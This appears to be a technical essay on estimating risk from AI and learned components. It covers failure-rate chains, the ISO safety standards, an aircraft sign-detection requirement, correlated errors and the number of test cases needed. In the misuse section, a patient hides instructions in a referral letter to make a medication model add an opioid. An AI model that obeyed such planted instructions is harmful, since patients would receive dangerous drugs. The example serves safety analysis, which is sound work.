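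Each option turns the target into a testable requirement on one factor. If no test case fails, testing the requirement on staff takes about 300 planted errors, while testing the other takes about 15,000 lists. But the requirement on staff may be harder to meet, because few people stay alert for rare errors. Staff check about 550 lists a day, and a dangerous error turns up roughly every other day.

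Srivastava and Sah work out how to divide a budget between the model and checking. The best split is where an extra pound spent on the model prevents as much expected loss as an extra pound spent on checking. Because the factors multiply, reducing one prevents more loss when the other is high. They argue that organisations tend to spend too much on models and too little on oversight, but their results are theoretical and they have no spending data to support this.

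The hospital could meet its target and still see two harms in five years. If the harms are independent, an average of one per five years gives a 63% chance of at least one in that time and a 26% chance of two or more. The estimate is also uncertain, and the uncertainties in its factors multiply. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, the highest estimate of the failure rate is three times the lowest, and the highest estimates of the probability of harm and the severity are each twice the lowest. The highest estimate of the loss is therefore twelve times the lowest.

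One serious harm a year may also be an improvement. If doctors writing the lists by hand caused three a year, the system would prevent two. Srivastava therefore distinguishes total loss from incremental loss, which is the loss with the system minus the loss without it. The hospital would need to study its old process to make that comparison.

### Finding the factors with fault trees and event trees

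The example gave the steps, but engineers have to find them for a real system, often by drawing two kinds of diagram.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define it as a top event, the events that contribute to it, and gates that connect them. An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst starts with the hazard, lists its possible causes, then the causes of those causes, and stops at events that need no further splitting.

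A car that parks itself might hit a pedestrian hidden behind an object. To avoid this, the car has to detect the pedestrian and then brake. Detection depends on lighting, rain, fog and the angle of the sun, while braking depends on speed and on whether the ground is wet or covered in snow. These conditions can be given measurable limits, such as visibility below 60 metres for the thickest class of fog. A tester can reproduce that fog or count how often it occurs, which is much harder to do with "danger of collision".

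In the hospital, the top event would be a draft that contains a dangerous drug. An OR gate might lead to three causes: the model copied a prescription that a doctor had stopped, confused two drugs with similar names, or missed an allergy. If these caused 120, 50 and 30 errors a year and never occurred in the same draft, they would add up to the 200. If some drafts had two causes, the sum would be too high. The allergy branch might end in an AND gate, because the model misses an allergy only when someone has recorded it in an unusual place and the model does not check there. The analyst multiplies the probability of the unusual record by the probability that the model misses the allergy in such cases.

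An event tree works forwards from the failure. Its first branch divides the 200 errors into 190 that staff catch and 10 that they miss. Its second divides the 10 into one that causes serious harm and nine that don't. The probability at each branch applies only to the cases that reach it. If the hospital found that pharmacies sometimes refuse to dispense the dangerous drug, it would add a branch for those refusals and could measure them separately.

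Both kinds of tree contain only what somebody thought of. If nobody imagined that the model might mix up two patients with the same surname, that cause has no branch and adds nothing to the total, so the estimate comes out too low.

### How the standards divide the chain

ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices (*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*, 2019), separates a hazard from the hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) explains that a sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation, which then results in harm. To estimate the probability of harm, manufacturers often multiply the probability of reaching the hazardous situation (P1) by the probability that the situation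 leads to harm (P2).

The values of P1 and P2 depend on what the manufacturer calls the hazardous situation. If it is a patient going home with a dangerous list, P1 is 1 in 20,000 and P2 is 10%. If it is the dangerous draft itself, P1 is 1 in 1,000 and P2 is 0.5%. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives 1 in 200,000 both times, but the staff check is counted in P1 in the first case and in P2 in the second. Two manufacturers who compared their values of P1 without checking that they had defined the hazardous situation the same way could think that one product was twenty times safer than the other.

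In *Probability of Occurrence*, an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary argued that nobody should ever use the split into P1 and P2, because it is a teaching device from an annex that creates no requirements. O'Leary is right about the annex, which ISO labels as informative. Regulators in Britain and the US accept the standard as the main guide to managing device risks, according to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*. A manufacturer can follow the standard without the split. The split is still useful in practice for AI systems, because a test set can show how often a model is wrong but not how often a wrong answer injures someone.

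A model can also make more than one kind of error, and each kind needs its own chain of factors. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) point out that a missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually means worry and further tests. In their calculations, changing the ratio between the risks of the two errors by a factor of ten raised the overall risk by as much as 196%. They also examined 30 recent papers on medical machine learning and found that most measured performance without considering these risks.

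*ISO 26262*, the standard for faults in the electronics of road vehicles, splits a hazard into three factors. Analysts rate the severity of the possible injury from S0 to S3, exposure to the dangerous driving situation from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3. Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time, and C3 is the worst rating. A table converts the three ratings into a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The US road-safety agency NHTSA reproduces the table in a study of automated lane centring. When all three ratings are 1 or more, the table gives the same result as adding them up. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

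In one of NHTSA's examples, the system steers too little at more than 100 km/h on a divided highway, and the driver isn't paying attention. The car could hit a solid object beside the road, and the crash may be fatal (S3). Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation (E4), and the driver can't react in time (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets level D.

This list does not include the probability that the system fails. O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* explains that engineers following ISO 26262 use the level to look up what work the standard requires, rather than calculating a value for the risk. A presentation from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, describes this as an advantage over IEC 61508, a more general safety standard that uses component failure rates. The required work replaces a stated failure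 rate, as it does with the levels of rigour in aviation and defence.

Controllability covers part of the probability of harm given failure in the risk equation, but it stops being useful once nobody is driving. NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard for cars without a steering wheel or pedals and gave highly automated vehicles the worst rating, C3, throughout. The hospital equivalent would be sending drafts straight to patients. All 200 errors would then reach patients instead of 10, and serious harms would rise from one a year to 20. ISO still lists the relevant part of the standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), as current but has marked it for revision.

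NHTSA's study leaves out sensors that misread the road while their electronics work properly, which is a typical way for a learned component to go wrong. The companion standard *ISO 21448* (ISO, 2022) covers these cases. In its chain of events, a triggering condition in the driving situation exposes a weakness in the system, which leads to hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. This is a failure if a requirement limits false braking, although no part is broken.

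The financial paper borrows its factors for AI agents from banking. Banks estimate the loss on a loan from the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the money they would then lose, and the amount outstanding. For an agent, these become the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can affect. Severity is lower if someone is likely to detect the action in time and undo it. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is limited because banks have long records of defaults, whereas harmful actions by agents are rare and attackers keep changing their methods.

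### Harm without a failure, and misuse

All of these calculations start with a system failure. Srivastava and Sah assume in their proof that harm cannot occur without one. Srivastava later dropped that assumption and wrote separate equations for harm from correct behaviour and harm from misuse.

The peanut oil that the menu didn't mention was one example of harm without a failure. In the hospital, a list might name the right drugs and doses in English, and a patient who reads little English might take a double dose. The equation for this pathway has no failure factor:

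> expected harm per exposure = P(harm from correct behaviour) × average severity of that harm

To measure this harm, the hospital must follow up patients whose lists were correct. ISO 21448 includes a version of this problem under the name "insufficiency of specification". For example, a car may be unable to respond to an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification. Once the hospital discovers the language problem, it can require a translation for patients who need one. A missing translation then counts as a failure, and the hospital can measure its rate like that of any other failure.

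Misuse means that someone uses the system for a purpose its makers did not intend. A patient might, for example, hide instructions in a referral letter to make the model add an opioid to the list. Srivastava's equation for this pathway is:

> expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt and the safeguards) × average severity given success

Testers can estimate the chance of success by attacking the system themselves, but the estimate holds only for the version they attacked and the effort they put in. The number of attempts is much less stable. If 50 people a year try the trick and 2% succeed, one person a year gets the drug. If the trick spreads online and 500 people a year try it, ten get the drug, even though the system is no weaker. SaferAI, a group that models AI risks, splits misuse into finer steps.

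ISO uses "misuse" more narrowly, excluding any intention to cause harm. It also distinguishes direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway driving system in a town, from indirect misuse, such as falling asleep when the car needs supervision. A sleeping driver is less able to correct the car when it steers badly, so this kind of misuse raises the probability that a failure causes harm, rather than the probability of the failure itself. Hospital staff who approve drafts without reading them have the same effect.

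Analysts add the expected harm from the three pathways to get the total. If they count the same injury under two pathways, the total will be too high, which is a safer error than underestimating the harm.

### When errors and safeguards fail together

In the hospital, the 5% has to be the share of the model's own errors that staff miss. Suppose the hospital measured it with planted errors instead, and nine in ten of those were easy to spot, such as an adult dose on a child's list. Staff missed 2% of the easy errors and 32% of the hard ones, which averages out at 5%. But half of the model's own errors are hard to spot, such as a drug that is dangerous only in combination with another that the patient takes at home. Staff would then miss 17% of the model's errors. About 34 a year would reach patients instead of 10, and the hospital should expect 3.4 serious harms a year.

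This also undermines the plan to cut errors to 1 in 5,000. If the improved model makes no easy mistakes but still makes 40 hard ones a year, staff will miss 32% of them, or about 13. The hospital would have met its requirement for the model but would still expect about 1.3 serious harms a year, more than six times its target. The equation remains correct, but reducing the model's error rate also raised the share of errors that staff miss.

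Severity can shift in the same way. Srivastava compares invented versions of an AI agent with and without a limit on what it can do. The limit cuts the probability that a failure causes harm from 80% to 1%. The average severity of the remaining harms rises from 60 to 70 units, because the harms that get past the limit are the larger ones, but the expected loss still falls from 1.92 to 0.028 units per session.

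Similar problems arise with two safeguards. Suppose the hospital replaces its single check with a program that misses 10% of the model's errors and a pharmacist who misses 20% of them. Multiplying these rates gives a 2% chance that both miss an error, which is correct only if they miss errors independently. Engineers call failures dependent when multiplying their separate probabilities does not give the probability that they occur together, a definition reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*.

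Without evidence about dependence, the two rates still limit the joint rate. Both safeguards cannot miss an error more often than the better one does alone, so the joint rate is at most 10%. It could also be zero, if the pharmacist catches everything the program misses. For any two safeguards with failure rates *a* and *b*, the limits are:

> the larger of 0 and (*a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of *a* and *b*

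With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the joint rate is therefore between 0 and 0.1, not necessarily 0.02. Of the model's 200 errors a year, between 0 and 20 would reach patients, compared with 4 if the safeguards were independent. At the upper limit, the pharmacist adds no protection. Srivastava would assume independence only with evidence for it, such as separate code, data, suppliers and causes of failure. A program and a pharmacist who both rely on the same out-of-date patient record would not meet this condition.

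The hospital can replace this wide range with a measurement by collecting errors that the program has missed, mixing them into the pharmacist's normal work and counting how many the pharmacist misses. If the pharmacist misses 20% of them, the joint rate is 2% after all, but a 70% miss rate makes it 7%, and patients take home 14 dangerous lists a year.

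## Deriving a model's required error rate from a system's safety target

The hospital derived its model's limit from a target it chose itself, but in aviation, regulators set the targets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a neural network's limit from one of these targets. It starts with how often an aircraft's warning system may malfunction per hour of flight and works back to how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

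The system is a braking aid for taxiing aircraft. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and the network looks for No Entry signs, which mark areas that aircraft must not enter. When the component confirms a sign, the aid warns the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out. Pai adapts and corrects an earlier assessment of the system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

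### From flight hours to signs

Pilots still have to watch for the signs themselves, so the warning is only an extra layer of protection. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing or false warning as "minor", the class for failures that slightly reduce safety margins or slightly add to the crew's workload. A minor failure may happen at most once per thousand flight hours on average (10⁻³ per flight hour).

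Pai's fault tree traces a faulty warning to the cockpit warning system, the controller that decides whether to warn, other hardware, or the detection of signs. The earlier tree treated a missing warning as a loss of the whole warning function. Pai points out that a warning can be missing even when all the equipment works, because the network didn't detect the sign.

Engineers normally leave software errors out of such trees and deal with them through levels of rigour. Pai puts the network in, and so has to explain how software that always gives the same answer to the same image can have a probability of failure. The randomness comes from the images, since the aircraft meets some scenes more often than others:

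> P(failure) = the sum of P(image) over all images that the network gets wrong

Pai expects aviation rules to require both a level of rigour and a numerical target for learned components.

The fault tree allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. Pai then halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, citing an average of two No Entry signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. Only the number of signs explains the halving. The length of the flight belongs to an earlier step, as the full conversion shows:

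> 10⁻³ per flight hour × 4 hours = 4 × 10⁻³ per flight
>
> one tenth of that, for missed signs = 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight
>
> 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight ÷ 2 signs per flight = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign

The result is a rate per sign, but Pai labels it "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others. "Per taxi operation" would be equivalent if the aircraft met one sign on the way out and one on the way in. "Per flight" is wrong, because two signs at 2 × 10⁻⁴ each make 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An engineer who trusted that label and halved the number again would get a budget of 10⁻⁴ per sign. The error is harmless here because the requirement Pai eventually sets would satisfy either figure.

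Flight hours are an awkward unit for a hazard that exists only on the ground. An aircraft may pass as many signs on a one-hour flight as on a four-hour flight, but a limit per flight hour allows a quarter as many failures on the shorter flight. With the same two signs and one-tenth share, the model's allowed error rate there would be only 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign.

### Six detections out of twelve

The component can miss the sign in some images and still confirm it. An aircraft may taxi at up to 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres per second. The design allows the pilot three seconds to react and assumes braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, so the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The camera has to pick up signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to process 12 images. The component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six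 of them, in any order, so it fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in seven or more.

Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, independently of the other images. The probability of at least seven misses in 12 then follows from the binomial formula:

> P(component misses the sign) = the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

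C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. There are 792 ways to choose seven, so at *p* = 0.1 the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the terms for 8 to 12 misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

| Miss rate per image | Signs missed per million | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
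| 0.1 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.124 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 670 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 3,900 | 20 |

The component uses up its budget at a miss rate of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The margin is useful because the failure rate rises much faster than the miss rate. Doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the component lose nearly 80 times as many signs.

The limit also depends on the confirmation rule. If five detections were enough, the network could miss about 17% of images under the formula, but if seven were required, it could miss only about 8%. A lenient rule makes the limit on missed signs easier to meet, but it also makes false warnings more likely, because fewer mistaken detections are needed to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai considers only approaches where there is a sign and leaves false detections to future work, but concedes that omitting them makes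 the requirements too optimistic.

Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution rather than the binomial, and derived a five-detection rule with a miss rate of up to 0.19. With those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per approach, twice the budget.

### How many test images

Testers can only estimate the network's miss rate from a sample, so Pai sets two limits. The true miss rate must be at most 0.124, and the rate measured in testing must be at most 0.1. The second limit is the same as requiring a recall of at least 0.9 in testing, meaning the network must find the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one.

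The gap of 0.024 between the two limits allows for an unrepresentative sample. Pai uses only half of it, so the test may misjudge the true rate by at most 0.012. To find how many images this takes, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a rate measured on *n* independent samples is off by more than ε:

> P(the measured rate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

Pai wants this chance to be at most 1 in 1,000. Solving for *n* gives:

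> *n* ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), so *n* must be at least 26,393

Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of samples required. The inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, so it often requires more data than necessary. Pai notes that a normal approximation to the binomial could require fewer samples. For a miss rate near 0.1, with the same tolerance and confidence, the approximation would require about 6,800 samples.

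Both figures count independent samples, and 12 images from the same 1.2 seconds are not independent.

### Twelve images of the same sign

If snow covers half of a sign and the network misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it again in the next, taken a tenth of a second later. The binomial formula, however, assumes that errors in different images are independent.

Pai admits that the images break this assumption. They form a sequence from one scene, and the network has no memory, so its outputs are correlated too. But Pai argues that the requirements remain valid, partly because random failure lies between a network that always succeeds and one that always fails. Since Pai derived the requirements from the budget, they meet it "by construction". Pai also argues that the formula is only for writing the requirements. When engineers check whether a component meets them, they must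 use realistic, correlated images.

The argument from construction fails because a miss rate of 0.1 meets the budget only if the images are independent. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten and detects every image of the other nine also has a recall of 0.9, but it misses 500 times as many signs as the budget allows.

A much milder case is enough to break the budget. The following calculation is not in Pai's paper. Suppose the network misses one sign in 1,000 in every image, perhaps because the paint has faded, and misses all other signs independently in 10% of images:

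> share of signs missed = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00105
>
> share of images missed = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1009

The component now fails about five times as often as allowed. The miss rate per image has risen by less than 0.001, which a test with a tolerance of 0.012 cannot reliably detect. The component would stay within the budget only if no more than about one sign in 6,700 were of this kind.

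Pai's point about verification is better. Pai's first requirement limits missed signs per taxi operation to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a realistic test of that requirement could expose the faded sign. But the only sample size Pai calculates is for the rate per image. If testers used all 12 images from each approach, 26,393 images would cover about 2,200 approaches. On average, two of those would involve a sign the network never detects, and there is an 11% chance that none would.

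Research on cars supports the objection. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that detections are independent between time steps, because detections close together in time are highly correlated. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. If the gaps were short, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

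Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, faced the same problem when they worked out how often a self-driving car might hit a stopped vehicle. They assumed that the detector's misses were independent, which they considered appropriate for typical cars. But they wrote that a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it, and concluded that typical and unusual cars need different formulas.

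### Limiting failures per sign

A requirement on recall alone therefore cannot protect the budget. The test also has to count whole signs:

> Within its operating conditions, the component shall fail to confirm at most 1 in 5,000 No Entry signs. The team shall show this with 95% confidence, counting each approach to a sign as one trial, however many images it contains.

This takes more testing, about 15,000 trials without a failure, like the hospital's requirement of one dangerous error in 5,000 lists. At 12 images each, that is 180,000 images, nearly seven times Pai's sample. The approaches must also be varied, unlike many of SMIRK's images, which are near-copies of each other. A recall of 0.9 is still worth requiring as a smaller early check, since a network that falls well short of it is unlikely to pass the larger test.

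Pai also defines a "tolerable miss ratio", the share of the 12 images in which the network may miss the sign. Pai limits it to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. It isn't clear how to apply this limit. If it applies to every approach, three misses are too many, and a network that exactly meets the 0.1 requirement would break the limit on 11% of approaches. If it applies only on average, it adds nothing to the 0.1 requirement, which is stricter.

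*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) shows how to count events in practice. Taiwo and Ekechi took recorded video of pedestrians, placed simulated stationary robots in the scene, and checked whether each robot would have stopped when someone came too close. They grouped consecutive dangerous moments into one event and counted it as missed only if the robot never stopped during it.

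Taiwo and Ekechi also account for the correlation between video frames when they estimate uncertainty. They cut the recordings into ten-second blocks, drew blocks at random with repeats to build 1,000 new versions of the data, and measured how much the results varied between versions. Keeping neighbouring frames together preserves most of the correlation between them. They describe the resulting intervals as approximate because the recordings contained few blocks.

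### Situations with different error rates

An average miss rate can also hide a problem when no single sign is unusual. Suppose an aircraft meets fog on one approach in ten. The network misses the sign in 30% of foggy images and 7.8% of the others, so its overall miss rate is 10%, as required. Even if the images within each approach are independent, the component loses 3.9% of the signs in fog, by the binomial formula. Across all approaches, the loss rate is about 19 times the budget.

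In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a method for finding such differences. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate the model's performance separately in each. They then weight the results by how often each situation occurs. If the system isn't sure which situation it is in, engineers can split the evidence between situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% probability that it was raining when a failure happened, the failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

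The method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. For 22 observations, with five successes and 17 failures, the method adds two imaginary observations to represent uncertainty, so belief is 5/24, disbelief is 17/24 and uncertainty is 2/24. Without other information, it assigns half of the uncertainty to success and half to failure, giving an estimated success rate of 6/24, or 0.25.

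Those figures come from a test in which Herd and colleagues ran an object detector on street images and counted how many of the people in them it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
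| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 is a fair description of clear days, but the detector's estimated recall in fog at dawn or dusk is just 0.25. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 22 people. Still, if the 22 observations were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.45, well below the pooled figure. Weighting the situations gives the same overall recall but about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for how little data some situations have.

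To use these estimates in Pai's derivation, an engineer would have to apply the binomial formula to each situation's miss rate and then average the results. Averaging the miss rates first would repeat the error in the fog example.

Splitting the data leaves many situations with almost none. The street images included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method gives an estimated recall of one third, which comes entirely from the imaginary observations. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. Similarly, results for ordinary signs on a clear day would hide failures on a faded one, so the requirement per sign is still necessary.

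In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to assess how confident engineers can be, given their evidence, that a model meets a numerical safety requirement. Pai notes that their work might also help engineers choose the numbers, but that it does not explain how.

In the stopped-car example, Salay and colleagues allow for both situations and uncertainty. They treat the acceptable probability of a crash as a "risk budget" and divide it among the hazards that a detector's mistakes can cause. Their car tracks objects between frames and loses track of a vehicle only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Five more missed frames can then interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash. They therefore calculate the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, the maximum number of frames in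 a single approach.

They tested the detector separately on ordinary and crowded scenes, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for each miss rate. In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames, which gave an upper value of 6.7%. In crowded scenes, the miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but there were only 67 frames, so the upper value was 11%. Crowded scenes made up at most 4.3% of the total but contributed 89% of the estimated risk, mostly because there was so little data on them. If the detector had had the same miss rate over 1,479 crowded frames, the estimated risk would have been about a ninth as large.

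Salay and colleagues calculate a final crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, for a detector that processes ten frames a second. If there is an intersection every 500 metres, as they assume, even this small probability allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres. Some of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including a stopped car at every intersection and a crash every time the detector misses 14 frames.

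## How testing bounds the probability of failure

In the stopped-car study, crowded scenes dominated the estimated risk mainly because 67 frames are too few to rule out a high miss rate. The failure rates a test can rule out depend on how many independent cases it contains and how many of them fail.

Take a model that fails on each case with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other cases. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 100, that chance is 37% for 100 cases and just under 5% for 299. A team that sees 299 clean cases can therefore reject any failure rate of 1 in 100 or more, because a model that bad would do this well less than 5% of the time. In general, *n* clean cases support a failure rate below *p* at confidence *c* when:

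> (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *c*, which means *n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

For small limits at 95% confidence, the number of clean cases required is about 3 divided by the limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave Pai's figure of 26,393 samples, would require about 1.5 million clean cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000, because it does not account for failures being rare.

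The 95% confidence level limits the chance that a bad model passes, not the chance that a model that passed is bad. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models on 299 cases each. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 fail once in 100 cases on average. All ten good models pass, but so do about 49 of the bad ones, so most of the models that passed are bad. To estimate the probability that a particular model is good, a buyer also needs some information about it from before the test.

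### When a test finds failures

A model can fail some cases and still pass a test if the test is large enough. The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which the test would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. For example, one failure in 2,995 cases gives an upper bound of about 1 in 630. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with one failure, the team would need about 4,740 cases.

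*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that testers choose the size of a test and the number of failures allowed to control two risks: accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials to control the risk of accepting a bad system, but it rejects many good ones. The table shows this for a failure probability limit of 1 in 1,000. In every row, a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

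| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |

A model that fails once in 2,000 cases would meet the requirement but still fail the smallest test more than 75% of the time. Its developer can pay for a larger test or build a much better model.

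The team has to choose the number of cases and the number of failures it will allow before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for no failures in 2,995 cases, finds one, and carries on to 4,740 in the hope of finding no more. Either test alone would, 5% of the time, pass a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, but a team that allows itself both tests will pass that model 7.6% of the time. Extending the test again to 6,300 cases raises this to 9.4%, and a team that kept extending it indefinitely would eventually pass. Moving the limit after seeing the result has the same effect. The team may report that one failure in 2,995 supports a rate below 1 in 630, but if it then makes 1 in 630 the requirement, any result would have passed.

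Developers will also want to repair whatever the test uncovered. Strictly, that gives them a new model and resets the count of clean cases to zero. Statisticians have tried to keep using the old data through reliability growth models, which predict the repaired program's reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied one to a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, they had run it for 70 times the new estimate, so each improvement took more testing than the last. The most frequent faults show up first, and the rare ones that remain take a long time to find and improve reliability little when removed. Most of these models also assume that every repair works,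 but a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount.

### Testing the links instead of the chain

Testing the parts of a system can take far less work than testing the whole. The hospital that drafts medication lists with a language model could require the model to make dangerous errors in at most 1 in 1,000 lists and staff to miss at most 1% of those errors. If both limits hold, a dangerous error gets past the staff in at most 1 in 100,000 lists.

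To show this directly, the hospital would need about 300,000 lists without a missed error, which is 18 months of its output, and someone more careful than the staff would have to check every list again. To test the two limits separately, the hospital needs 2,995 lists without a dangerous error, and staff must catch all 299 planted errors. Together, these tests need about a ninetieth as many cases as the direct test.

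Planting errors reduces the number of lists needed to test the staff, who can miss an error only when there is one. If the model errs once in 1,000 lists, testing the staff on 300 errors takes about 300,000 lists without planting and 300 with it.

In exchange, the hospital has to assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own. If they are easier, staff could pass the test and still miss far too many real errors. The direct test doesn't need this assumption because it uses the model's own errors.

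Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the two is wrong could be as high as 10%. To guarantee at least 95% confidence that both bounds hold, the hospital could test each at 97.5% confidence, which takes 3,688 lists and 368 planted errors.

The 90% guarantee is cautious when neither test finds a failure. A system that let through more than 1 in 100,000 would have to be bad at one step or mediocre at both, and it would pass both tests without a failure at most 0.25% of the time. The hospital would then have better evidence for the combined limit than for the limit on either step. The 90% figure matters more when the tests find failures and the hospital multiplies the resulting bounds.

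### Cases that resemble each other

All these numbers are counts of independent cases. Suppose a team tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts but writes them by filling in 50 templates, such as "How do I make [substance] at home?", with 20 variations each. If the chatbot handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the others from the same template too, so testing them adds little information.

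Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. It uses the correlation between results from the same template, which is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different templates and 1 if they always agree. With *m* prompts per template and a correlation of *ρ*:

> effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149. If the chatbot gets all 1,000 prompts right, the team can claim a failure rate below about 2%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent prompts would support.

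Adding more variations of the same 50 templates barely helps. Using 10,000 prompts raises the effective number of independent cases only to 165, and no number of prompts can raise it above 167. If the team spread the original 1,000 prompts over 500 templates, it would have the equivalent of 769 independent cases. Even a small correlation between results from the same pharmacist has a similar effect on the hospital's test. If ten pharmacists each check 30 planted errors and that correlation is 0.05, the 300 results are equivalent to about 122 independent ones.

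The correction is only approximate for rare failures, and a clean test has no failures from which to estimate the correlation. A cautious team can count each template as a single case, as with the approaches to a No Entry sign. Fifty clean templates then support an upper limit of only about 6% on the probability of failure. Cases recorded in normal operation are also correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as an independent trial but call the assumption approximate "at best", because successive decisions concern the same stretch of road.

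### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than cases. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of *t* hours without failure is e^(−λ*t*), so it takes about 3/λ failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure for the same limit, 115,000 years, is lower because that much testing gives only an even chance of another billion hours without failure.

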